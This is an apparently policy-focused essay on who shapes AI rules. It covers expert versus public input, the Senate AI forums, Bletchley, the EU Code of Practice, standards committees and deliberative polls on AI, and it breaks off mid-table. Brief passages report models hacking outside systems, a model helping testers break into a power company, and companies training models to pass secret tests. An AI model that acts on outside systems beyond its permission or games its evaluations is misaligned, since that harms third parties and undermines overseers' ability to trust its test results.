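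In a March 2026 debate included in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), Schmidt argued that companies can't test everything before they release a model, because new abilities emerge unexpectedly, but that they fix problems fast. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist and former chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that outsiders often have to find the problems for them. Facebook had promised to repair an advertising system that showed people different housing adverts depending on their race, but her students found that the repair made things worse. She said that teams of unpaid undergraduates did this kind of work.

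Schmidt objected that he had been talking about large language models, not advertising. Sweeney had an example of those too, from her class, which had spent a semester questioning ChatGPT and found racist and sexist answers. OpenAI added a filter, which then blocked questions about police violence against Black people. If undergraduates can find such faults, Schmidt was wrong to say that only people in the industry can understand what AI does. But these were Harvard students guided by a computer scientist, so the example is better evidence about independent experts than about ordinary users.

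### People on the receiving end

The people a system affects can sometimes spot its mistakes without technical training. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive from Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Many lost hours even though their condition hadn't improved. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that an assessor had recorded one person as having no foot problems because that person was an amputee. After legal aid lawyers sued, the state also found errors in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. The patients knew that the results made no sense, but finding out why took lawyers and access to the program. The algorithm was a scoring formula. A modern AI model is much more complex, so its mistakes would probably be harder to trace.

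Workers who prepare and check AI systems also see things that others don't. At the American Museum of Natural History debate, Kate Crawford, who studies the materials and labour behind AI, described people in Kenya and Malaysia who review AI outputs, sometimes for $2 a day and often without knowing what the model is for. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which the sociologist Milagros Miceli and colleagues launched in 2024, data labellers and content moderators act as researchers, investigating their own workplaces and publishing what they find. They are well placed to report on pay, pressure and confusing instructions, which affect the quality of the data, but less well placed to judge what a finished model can do.

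### When experts should come first

The best reason to give experts priority is that a well-intentioned rule can fail if the people who wrote it misunderstood the technology. Wheeler, for example, wrote in his essay that a parameter "measures the input size of the training data". A parameter is actually one of the numbers a model learns in training, and a small model can learn from an enormous amount of text. A law that capped parameters to limit data would restrict the wrong thing. Wheeler had run a technology regulator and still made a mistake that a competent engineer would have caught in minutes.

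Security is another reason to rely on experts. To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, evaluators may need details that would themselves help someone build one, so only a few people can safely see the evidence. But secrecy can also weaken trust. At Sellafield, the fuller story of the 1957 fire came out only after 1987, while the farmers were still waiting for the sheep restrictions to end, and it gave them one more reason to doubt official reassurances.

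AI also changes quickly. Schmidt said that a model now lasts only three or four months before a better one replaces it, so someone who spends a weekend learning about one model may soon be out of date. But some rules can stay the same when models change. Sweeney, for example, wants companies that sell AI for hiring to show that it complies with employment law.

The first argument against giving experts priority is that they have interests of their own, since the people who know most about a model often work for the company that sells it. Wheeler recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI. Nine days later, Altman warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law planned there. Wheeler pointed out that licences tend to protect the companies that already have them.

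Experts can also define a problem too narrowly. In remarks published by MIT Sloan, Schmidt said that "we've all become obsessed with bias", which he expected engineers to fix, and that the real issue was the manipulation of information. Someone who never saw an advert for a suitable flat because of their race might well rank those problems differently, and knowing how a model works wouldn't prove them wrong.

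The experts also disagree with each other. At the museum, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that AI much smarter than humans would kill us all. Schmidt thought that people could contain it. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, called the idea of a killer AI "speculative fiction", and the statistician Cynthia Rush saw no sign that today's systems pursue goals of their own. Telling a legislator to follow the experts doesn't help much, whichever of them the government invites. Their guesses are better than a layperson's, but somebody still has to decide how much to risk on one of them being right.

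### Fact, acceptable risk and cost

These arguments are easier to reconcile when the decision is split into three questions. The factual question is what will happen and how likely it is. The other two are how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the harm or pay to prevent it.

| Question | Selling upland lamb | Releasing an AI model | Who has the best claim to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | How much radiation would people get from eating it? | What can the model do, and how does it fail? | Those with relevant knowledge, including farmers and users |
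| Acceptable risk | Is that dose low enough? | Is the model safe enough if nobody can test everything? | Those exposed to the risk, with expert advice |
| Cost | Should farmers lose income to protect consumers? | Who suffers while the company fixes its mistakes? | The public and its representatives, after hearing from those who would pay |

Schmidt said at the museum that nobody can test a model for every new ability. His experience counts for a lot on that question, and Soares, who disagreed with him about almost everything else, said much the same. But Schmidt concluded from this that "you have to be tolerant" of mistakes, without saying that he had moved to a question about acceptable risk. The people who might lose a home or a job through those mistakes have at least as good a claim to make that judgment.

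The AIDS activist Martin Delaney wanted patients, not doctors, to judge which risks were worth running, according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*. Before becoming an activist, he had joined a drug trial that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. The side effects halted the trial, but Delaney thought he had got a fair deal. His principle doesn't do much to justify the risks AI companies take, because he was accepting a risk to his own body, whereas a company that releases a model also exposes people who never agreed to it. Those people can't each decide separately, so they need a collective way to do it, such as a parliament or perhaps a citizens' assembly.

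Making AI work better doesn't remove the need for such decisions. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even if a system reliably pursues the right objectives, people can still ask what right its makers had to choose them. His example is social media. It gave people many new ways to speak and organise, but they increasingly asked why a few companies should make the rules. By "legitimacy" he means whether people believe that power is rightful. People may therefore resist a system that performs well, and a crisis of legitimacy doesn't prove that the companies' rules were bad.

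David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how Americans spent about a decade arguing over a formula for allocating donated kidneys. Experts could estimate how many extra years of life each patient would gain from a transplant. One proposal was to maximize the total years gained, which would have moved kidneys from older patients to younger ones. More accurate estimates couldn't have settled whether that was fair. Patients and donors' families joined the doctors and scientists in the argument, and they eventually reached a compromise that gave expected years of life a smaller role. Most of those involved could accept it, though not everyone was happy with it.

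In practice the questions can be hard to separate, because a technical choice may settle a matter of risk or cost without anyone noticing. For more than 20 years the British government judged lamb by its radioactivity, treating anything above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram as unsafe. Then officials calculated the radiation dose people would receive. Even those who ate the most affected lamb would get no more than about 0.21 millisieverts a year, roughly a fifth of experts' usual benchmark. Farmers had spent years gathering sheep for tests partly because nobody had reconsidered what to measure.

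Yet when the government proposed to end the restrictions, a few Welsh farmers worried that shoppers wouldn't understand the discussion of risk and that Welsh lamb would lose its good reputation.

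## Who is in the room when rules for frontier AI are written?

Many of the rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are worked out in meetings that few outsiders can attend. The companies that build the models have attended nearly all of these meetings, while academics, trade unions and civil rights groups have attended some. People who represent only themselves, such as rejected job applicants, have attended almost none.

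People might be left out because they lack expertise, because the subject is secret, because taking part costs too much, or because the organisers would rather hear from someone else. Looking at who gets in can help show which reason applies. If the reason is expertise, independent experts should get in as easily as experts from companies. If it is secrecy, outsiders who promise confidentiality should get in. If it is cost, the meeting will be open but few people will come. If none of these patterns fits, the organisers most likely made a political choice about whom to hear.

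### The Senate's closed forums

In the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, and three colleagues hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums". *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists who attended. The first forum had 22 guests, including Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and about 60% came from well-known technology companies. More than 65 senators attended, but the press could not. According to Axios (2023), which obtained the schedule, only the four hosts could question the guests in the morning session.

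Schumer's main reason was expertise. Ordinary hearings revolve around senators' questions, and he thought that wouldn't work for something as complex as AI. VentureBeat reported that he wanted "the best of the best" to talk to one another while senators "just listen". In his *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he said Congress also needed sceptics from labour and civil rights groups, and called the guests "a very balanced group".

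Senator Elizabeth Warren disagreed, calling the meeting a chance for the industry to lobby Congress "without anybody to push back" (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*). That was an exaggeration, since the guests included the head of a large civil rights coalition. Todd Young, one of the hosts, challenged the critics to name someone who should have been on the list and wasn't (Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*). Justine Bateman, a writer and director, had an answer by the second forum: only one of the first 43 guests was an artist, although AI threatened many artists' livelihoods.

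Later forums were more mixed. Of the 127 people who attended the first seven, 13 came from unions, about 10%, close to the share of American workers who belonged to one. But the balance varied a lot. Miller counted only two civil liberties groups and one union among the 21 guests at the last forum, on national security. When technology companies there asked the government to "make big bets on AI", the union's president, Matthew Biggs, reminded them that this meant billions of dollars of taxpayers' money, a point that perhaps nobody else would have made.

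Guests could also attend without getting much time to speak. At one forum, 16 people shared two hours, and Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, ran out of time to say more about how banks' algorithms can discriminate. At the forum on catastrophic risk, Schumer gave each of the 17 guests up to 30 seconds to state their probability of doom. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, observed that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Russell was hardly neutral, since he had called for a pause in AI development, but if he was right, a panel of company experts would have given the senators a misleadingly calm answer.

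The need for expertise explains why Schumer invited experts, but not why the public couldn't watch them. A need for secrecy doesn't explain it well either, because Schumer's office later published participants' statements, even from the forum on catastrophic risk (*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*). A better defence is that people talk more freely in private, and Miller's sources thought they did. The head of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition firm, was among those who benefited, and he got a notable amount of airtime. On balance, the decision to exclude the public looks political.

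In May 2024 the four hosts published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and development and left most questions of regulation to Senate committees. Industry guests had asked for research funding. But Schumer had made innovation his central aim before the first forum, so the roadmap doesn't prove that the guests persuaded him.

### Bletchley Park

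On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The guest list in the government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and other organisations mostly from industry, 27 foreign governments and seven international organisations. There are no trade unions or consumer groups on the list.

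Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter of protest to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, which represents 5.5 million British workers, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories wrote that the "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). They wanted the summit to deal with people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan, as well as with catastrophes that might happen later.

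The guest list only partly supports the letter signatories' complaint that large technology companies dominated the event. Academic and civil society bodies outnumbered companies, and two of the signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were on the list. But most of the civil society places went to universities, think tanks and research institutes. These bodies may know a lot about workers, but workers don't elect their leaders and can't remove them.

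The official reason for the short list was that the venue could take only 100 people, as Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had announced (Verdict). That limit explains why the government had to choose, but not why it chose 40 organisations from industry and no union. Sunak's choice of subject explains this better. He said catastrophic risks were nothing to lose sleep over yet, but that the consequences "would be incredibly serious", as Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reported. Once the summit was about future catastrophes, unions' knowledge of automated dismissals seemed irrelevant.

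The UK government did consult more widely before the Bletchley summit. Its summary describes 24 events, most of them attended by ministers, where hundreds of people raised concerns about jobs, discrimination and disinformation. The organisations that helped to run the programme included the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK, a trade association, but no union. People at these events could tell ministers their concerns but couldn't respond to what the companies told ministers at Bletchley.

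### Drafting Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union let far more people take part. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet those duties. Companies that sign the Code can more easily prove that they comply with the law.

In July 2024 the European Commission (2024) invited AI companies, other businesses, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and independent experts to help with the drafting. They had less than four weeks to apply, mostly in August, when much of Europe is on holiday. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting, and 13 independent experts led the four working groups. People without an organisation or special expertise could answer a separate public consultation but had no obvious way to join the drafting.

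| Stage | Companies that provide models | Civil society and other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Working group meetings | Yes | Yes |
| Written comments on drafts | Yes | Yes |
| Separate workshops with the chairs | In every drafting round | One for civil society, after the third draft |
| Sight of the late draft | A few leading US companies, according to critics | No |
| Taskforce on applying the Code | Companies that signed | Not members |

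The Commission gave the companies separate workshops because they were the Code's "main addressees". This was reasonable up to a point, since a company knows better than anyone whether it can carry out a proposed test. To keep the process open, the Commission promised to share the minutes with all participants. Insiders interviewed for *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by campaign groups including Corporate Europe Observatory, said it didn't.

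The insiders also described the working group meetings, which took place online. Participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they liked, and officials normally considered the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or type comments, so they reacted to speakers with emojis. The European Commission gave a more flattering account, in which people offered verbal feedback, questioned the chairs and answered polls. Both accounts could be true, because participants could apply for speaking slots, though they sometimes had to apply before seeing the document under discussion.

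Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous sources, so its account isn't neutral. Its best evidence comes from lobbying papers. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the list of risks that companies had to assess to a list of optional ones. The third draft included that change. The chairs may have had other reasons for it, but a specific request followed by the requested change is stronger evidence of influence than most consultations provide. Google had complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other participants did outnumber developers, but participation didn't carry a vote.

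The companies' main advantage was that they could refuse to sign. One civil society participant said that without their signatures the Code would be "a joke", so officials had to offer them enough to get them to sign. Nemitz, a recently retired senior Commission official, and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that this overstated the companies' leverage, because the Commission could make the Code official without them. They also reported that a few US companies had private meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest draft. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government also wrote to the Commission to push back against the Code.

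Even so, the industry didn't get everything it wanted. When the final Code came out in July 2025, an association of technology companies complained that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden" on AI providers (CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025)).

Campaign groups also accused the Commission's outside consultants of conflicts of interest, in a complaint to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of the consultancies, Wavestone, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI tools and won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. The consultants reportedly collected questions for meetings and summarised written comments, which could affect what the chairs noticed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though he thought they could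 be a problem for democracy.

The Commission was also short of time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators chose a Code because the usual process for writing technical standards was too slow for the Act's timetable. That may excuse short deadlines, but sending out minutes takes little time.

Lack of expertise explains little of this inequality, because the Commission had already accepted the academics and rights organisations as eligible. Limited staff time explains more of it. Civil society groups often had only one or two people following the whole process, and they received the third draft nearly a month late and without warning. The inequality also came from choices about how to run the process, including the separate workshops and the early access to the draft.

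Companies still have closer access now that the Code is in use. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to agree how to apply the Code. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how to manage serious risks and comply with copyright law, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The writers' groups that fought over the copyright chapter aren't signatories, so they don't take part when companies and officials discuss what it requires.

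### The cost of sitting on a standards committee

The AI Act leaves many details of its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. A joint committee of Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards for AI. Most committee members join through national standards bodies, and their employers usually pay for their time and travel.

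Committee work favours organisations that can spare an expert for years. One day a week for three years comes to about 140 working days. That is worthwhile for a company whose product depends on the result, but a charity with three staff might have to give up most of its other work on AI. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the committee and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

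Some people on the committee speak for the public. The EU helps fund European organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests in standard-setting. They can attend and comment but have no vote. At the British government's events before Bletchley, participants praised standard-setting for being industry-led, open and based on consensus, but acknowledged that the barriers to taking part can be high. Taking part can be too expensive for most people even when the process is open to everyone.

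Writing these rules also requires expertise. A committee specifying how to measure a system's accuracy needs people who can spot a bad measurement. But it may also have to decide how many more errors a system is allowed to make for one group of people than for another, which isn't only a technical question.

Standards bodies sell the finished standards, so even reading them can cost money. In a 2024 case about toy standards, the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required access to standards that form part of EU law, but by the time a standard is finished, it is late to suggest changes.

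### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's new name for AI. No union, consumer group or university signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Musk, Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other executives attended (*Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, TechSpot, 2026).

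The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The document has no legal force, although it mentions possible future laws or regulations. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

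Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures, so it also affects people outside the companies, who have an interest in whether self-policing is enough. The usual case for negotiating such a pact with companies alone is that only they have to carry it out. It is also quick, which is an advantage after such failures. Trump had said on the same day that he didn't want to "stifle" the technology.

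At the meeting, Trump also backed building more data centres quickly despite local concerns, and promised that technology companies would benefit the surrounding areas, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Residents of those areas, like the ones who objected in Tucson, had no representative among the signatories. Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which could give the public a voice if he appointed someone to represent it.

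Trump chose to make the agreement with the industry, so only companies signed it. Lack of expertise can't explain why no one else did, since anyone can read a one-page document and a university computer scientist could have advised on the auditing. Trump also posted the text on social media, so it wasn't secret.

In December the White House announced that the six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

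### Testing models in secret

The US government also tests some models before the public can use them. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

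By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The public therefore knows little about how it operates, and can't easily tell whether anyone outside the government and the companies has a say or what counts as failing the tests.

There are good security reasons to keep some of this secret. A report on how a model helped testers break into a power company's computers could help a criminal do the same. Companies that knew exactly what was in a test could also train their models to pass it. But the government could safely name the agencies that do the testing, describe the kinds of risk they look for and explain how a company can appeal. The secrecy keeps the public out, and the part that security doesn't justify looks like a political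 choice.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the companies have let in outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the bank examiners who work inside large American banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These organisations can publish independently, but only on an agreed range of subjects. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

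Unlike other outsiders, evaluators with this access can check a company's claims about its unpublished tests. The need for such checks became clearer in September, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside evaluator who knew about the warnings might have made them harder to ignore.

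The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, though, because examiners work for public regulators with legal powers over the bank, while METR's staff work for a nonprofit and have access because Anthropic agreed to it. The arrangement also shows that secrecy doesn't have to exclude all outsiders, since the companies could choose people they trusted and keep the right to redact the outsiders' reports.

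Anthropic and OpenAI chose these evaluators for their technical knowledge. That excludes laypeople, with good reason, because someone who can't read the code or design a test would learn little from being in the office. But it is other people's job to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they need to be able to understand the evaluators' findings.

### American states

California shows that experts can write policy on frontier AI more openly. Its governor asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. One of the group's three leaders was Cuéllar, who had once proposed a public defender for lay commenters. In March 2025 the group put a draft online with a feedback form. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records more than 60 submissions. Universities, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them, leaving at most a quarter from everyone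 else. The group had asked for views from "a wide range of experts", which may have discouraged other people from replying. But it summarised the feedback and explained how it had used it, as the "consult" promise requires and governments often forget to do.

Many other states have had to seek outside expertise. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, often because legislators had little technical knowledge and few staff. Only 18 had published a report. The reports gave more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they often discussed only briefly. Migineishvili and colleagues judged the reports partly against a list of risks drawn from research in their own field, so some of the differences may be matters of emphasis. They recommend including a broader range of people. If American states struggle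 to find people who understand AI, a poor country is likely to find it much harder.

### Countries outside the room

Most governments have had little part in international agreements on AI. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body looked at seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Seven rich countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. 118 countries had joined none. The only African governments on the guest list at Bletchley were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and the only Latin American one was Brazil.

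A small meeting can agree more quickly, and it makes sense to start with the countries where companies build the most advanced models. Later summits have reached more countries, but their priorities have shifted. MeriTalk reports that the Bletchley Declaration focused heavily on safety, while the 2026 New Delhi declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and innovation. Countries that joined late missed the discussion in which governments were most interested in restraining the companies.

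In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies meant to include everyone. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve as individuals and report each year on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. No more than two can come from the same country or institution, so a few rich countries can't fill it. The panel rightly excludes people without expertise, because its job is to assess evidence, not recommend particular policies. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

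The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member can take part, and companies, academics and civil society groups can contribute. Civil society groups may speak for parts of the public, but nobody selects ordinary people by lot to take part. Campaigners want to add a citizens' track. The Dialogue's chairs produce a summary, but the Dialogue can't bind anyone. It is much more open than the White House meeting, but the six companies at that meeting could change how they test their models the next day.

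The American objection is political. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. There are respectable arguments for that position, since a global regulator could be slow, and authoritarian governments would have a say in it. But if the country with the most powerful AI companies won't accept international rules, including more countries in meetings won't affect those companies much.

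Many governments struggle to take part in negotiations even when they are invited. Small countries may have only a few diplomats in Geneva to cover trade, health, refugees and everything else. Formal UN meetings have interpreters for six languages, but diplomats often settle the wording of documents in informal talks in English. The UN advisory body also found that none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters suitable for training large AI models was in a developing country.

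These problems of cost and national capacity can make it look as if a country has nothing to say. Suppose health workers in rural Ethiopia notice that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Amharic. Their government would have to find the money to send someone to Geneva, explain the problem in another language, and persuade people who could test the model properly to find out how often it happens.

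## What changes when ordinary people are informed and deliberate about AI?

People who spend a few hours learning about AI and discussing it come away knowing somewhat more and are much less likely to answer "don't know". On average they become more positive about AI, though they want more control over what it does. It is less clear whether the people who knew least at the start catch up.

Most of this evidence comes from deliberative polls, which involve people who would probably never answer a government consultation.

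### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the method's goal as finding out what a small, representative version of the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it.

Organisers survey a random sample of people on a list of proposals before and after a deliberative event. In between, participants get a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee has checked the briefing for balance. Participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and each group chooses questions to put to experts who disagree with one another. Participants don't have to agree on anything, because the result is the change in their individual answers.

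A computer program moderates Stanford's online forums. It manages the speaking queue, prompts people who haven't spoken, steps in if someone is uncivil and moves the group to the next proposal.

A good deliberative poll also has a control group, whose members answer both surveys but don't take part in the event. Organisers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change so that they don't mistake the effect of a news story, for example, for the effect of the event. In 2023, American participants rated the idea that chatbots should use people's past conversations without telling them. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), their average rating fell by 0.96, from 5.11 to about 4.15. The control group's rating also fell, by 0.37, so the event accounts for a drop of about 0.6, and the rest would probably have happened anyway.

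### An experiment in Norway

In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) used an unusually good control group. They recruited 207 people from Norway's population register in 2022. Of these, 118 discussed the government's use of AI and the other 89 discussed carbon capture. Both groups took part in the same kind of five-hour online event, as Arnesen explains in *Enhancing public sector AI*. Any difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to come from who chose to attend or from enjoying a day's discussion.

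The AI group considered whether the government should use AI to help decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a return-to-work meeting, and which prisoners get parole. According to the study's supplementary data, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), support rose by 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, after subtracting the other group's change. On parole, the AI group started slightly opposed (3.6, where 4 is neutral) and ended slightly in favour (4.5).

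Participants also rated their own knowledge of AI about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. Nobody tested what they actually knew, and people's confidence can grow faster than their knowledge, as the American surveys found. The experiment is good evidence that the event made people more supportive, but weaker evidence that knowledge was the reason, because they had also spent the day listening to experts and to each other.

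This doesn't necessarily contradict the surveys in which people who knew more about AI were more worried or less receptive, because someone can accept a particular parole tool after hearing how it would work and still worry about AI in general. Norwegians tend to trust their public authorities, so the same event might have a different effect where people don't.

### The company forums

Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI, sponsored a much larger forum in October 2023, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped run it. Participants discussed how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reported the results for Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

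A year later, Stanford's lab and Meta held another forum, on how AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, should interact with people (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). In November 2025 they held one on AI glasses and other wearable devices. That month the lab also ran a forum on agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *People Shaping AI*).

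| Subject and date | Countries | People who deliberated | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in government, 2022 | Norway | 118 | 89 |
| Chatbots, 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 1,108 |
| Agents, 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | nearly 900 | 1,033 |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2025 | United States | 254 | 340 |
| Wearables, 2025 | India, United States | 580 | yes |
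| Agents (six companies), 2025 | India, United States | 503 | none mentioned in the lab's announcement |

In the chatbot forum, the most consistent change was in views on personal data. Compared with the control group, participants in all four countries became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, with the largest drop in Brazil (1.15 points). They also became more willing to allow it if users knew and could delete their history, with the largest rise in Spain (0.99 points). Both changes were statistically significant in every country except Germany.

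Opinions on most other proposals barely moved. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries, 144 comparisons in all. Only 30 of the differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would have produced about seven. In the United States, four of the 36 differences were significant.

Even some of the large effects are doubtful. The largest in Germany was a 1.01-point rise, relative to the control group, in support for chatbots that rely mainly on the user's national organisations for information. Participants' support rose by only about 0.48 points, and the rest of the effect came from a 0.53-point fall among the controls, who hadn't attended anything. The controls had started out 0.7 points higher, so the two groups may have drifted back towards the same average.

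The wearables forum produced larger shifts. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reported the American results (2026) and covered India in a companion report (2026). These figures are for participants only and are not adjusted for the control group.

| Share of participants in favour | US before | US after | India before | India after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always watch, and decide for themselves when to record | 18% | 16% | 53% | 39% |
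| The AI assistant decides how people may use the glasses in public | 22% | 20% | 62% | 50% |
| Government decides how people may use them in public | 32% | 39% | 65% | 74% |
| No rules on using them in public | 36% | 24% | 42% | 37% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people may use them there | 63% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Americans' support for glasses that record on their own hardly changed, but opposition rose from 55% to 73%. Most of that increase must have come from people who had been neutral or had no opinion, since the share answering "don't know" fell from 13% to 4%.

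A fall in "don't know" answers can also make a proposal look more popular than it has become. American support for letting the government decide how people use the glasses in public rose by seven points, while "don't know" answers fell by about as much. The average rating among people who gave one barely moved. Deliberation had mainly helped undecided people choose a side, but an official who saw only the support figures might think it had persuaded Americans to want more government control.

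Deliberation didn't bring Indian and American participants closer on government control either. Indians were 33 points more in favour than Americans before the forum and 35 points more afterwards. One Indian participant said the government had the "strongest authority", while many Americans doubted government's motives and competence.

Participants in the six-company forum reached milder conclusions. They were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones, unless the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026).

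Only one of these polls was about an actual law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which covered algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. Because there were only 52 Coloradans, a result of 50% among them has a margin of error of about 14 points. The state later replaced the Act with a narrower law, weeks before the original was due to take effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the AI industry and the White House had objected to how much the original demanded of companies.

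### Do people become more positive about AI?

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose after deliberation in all 11 national samples in the Meta forums, by between one point in South Africa and 12 points in Turkey. In the United States it rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and from 38% to 47% in 2025. Americans were therefore less positive after deliberating in 2025 than before deliberating in 2023. The two samples were made up of different people, but two years of ordinary life with AI seem to have changed American opinion more than a forum did.

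Participants became more positive about AI while still recognizing its faults. In the chatbot forum, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Some people may have become more positive simply by using chatbots, since the share who had tried ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points in each country during the forum.

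### Who learned the most?

Unlike the Norwegian experiment, the chatbot forum tested what participants knew. The table averages the share of correct answers to five questions.

| Country | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30% | 34% | 4 |
| Spain | 35% | 45% | 9 |
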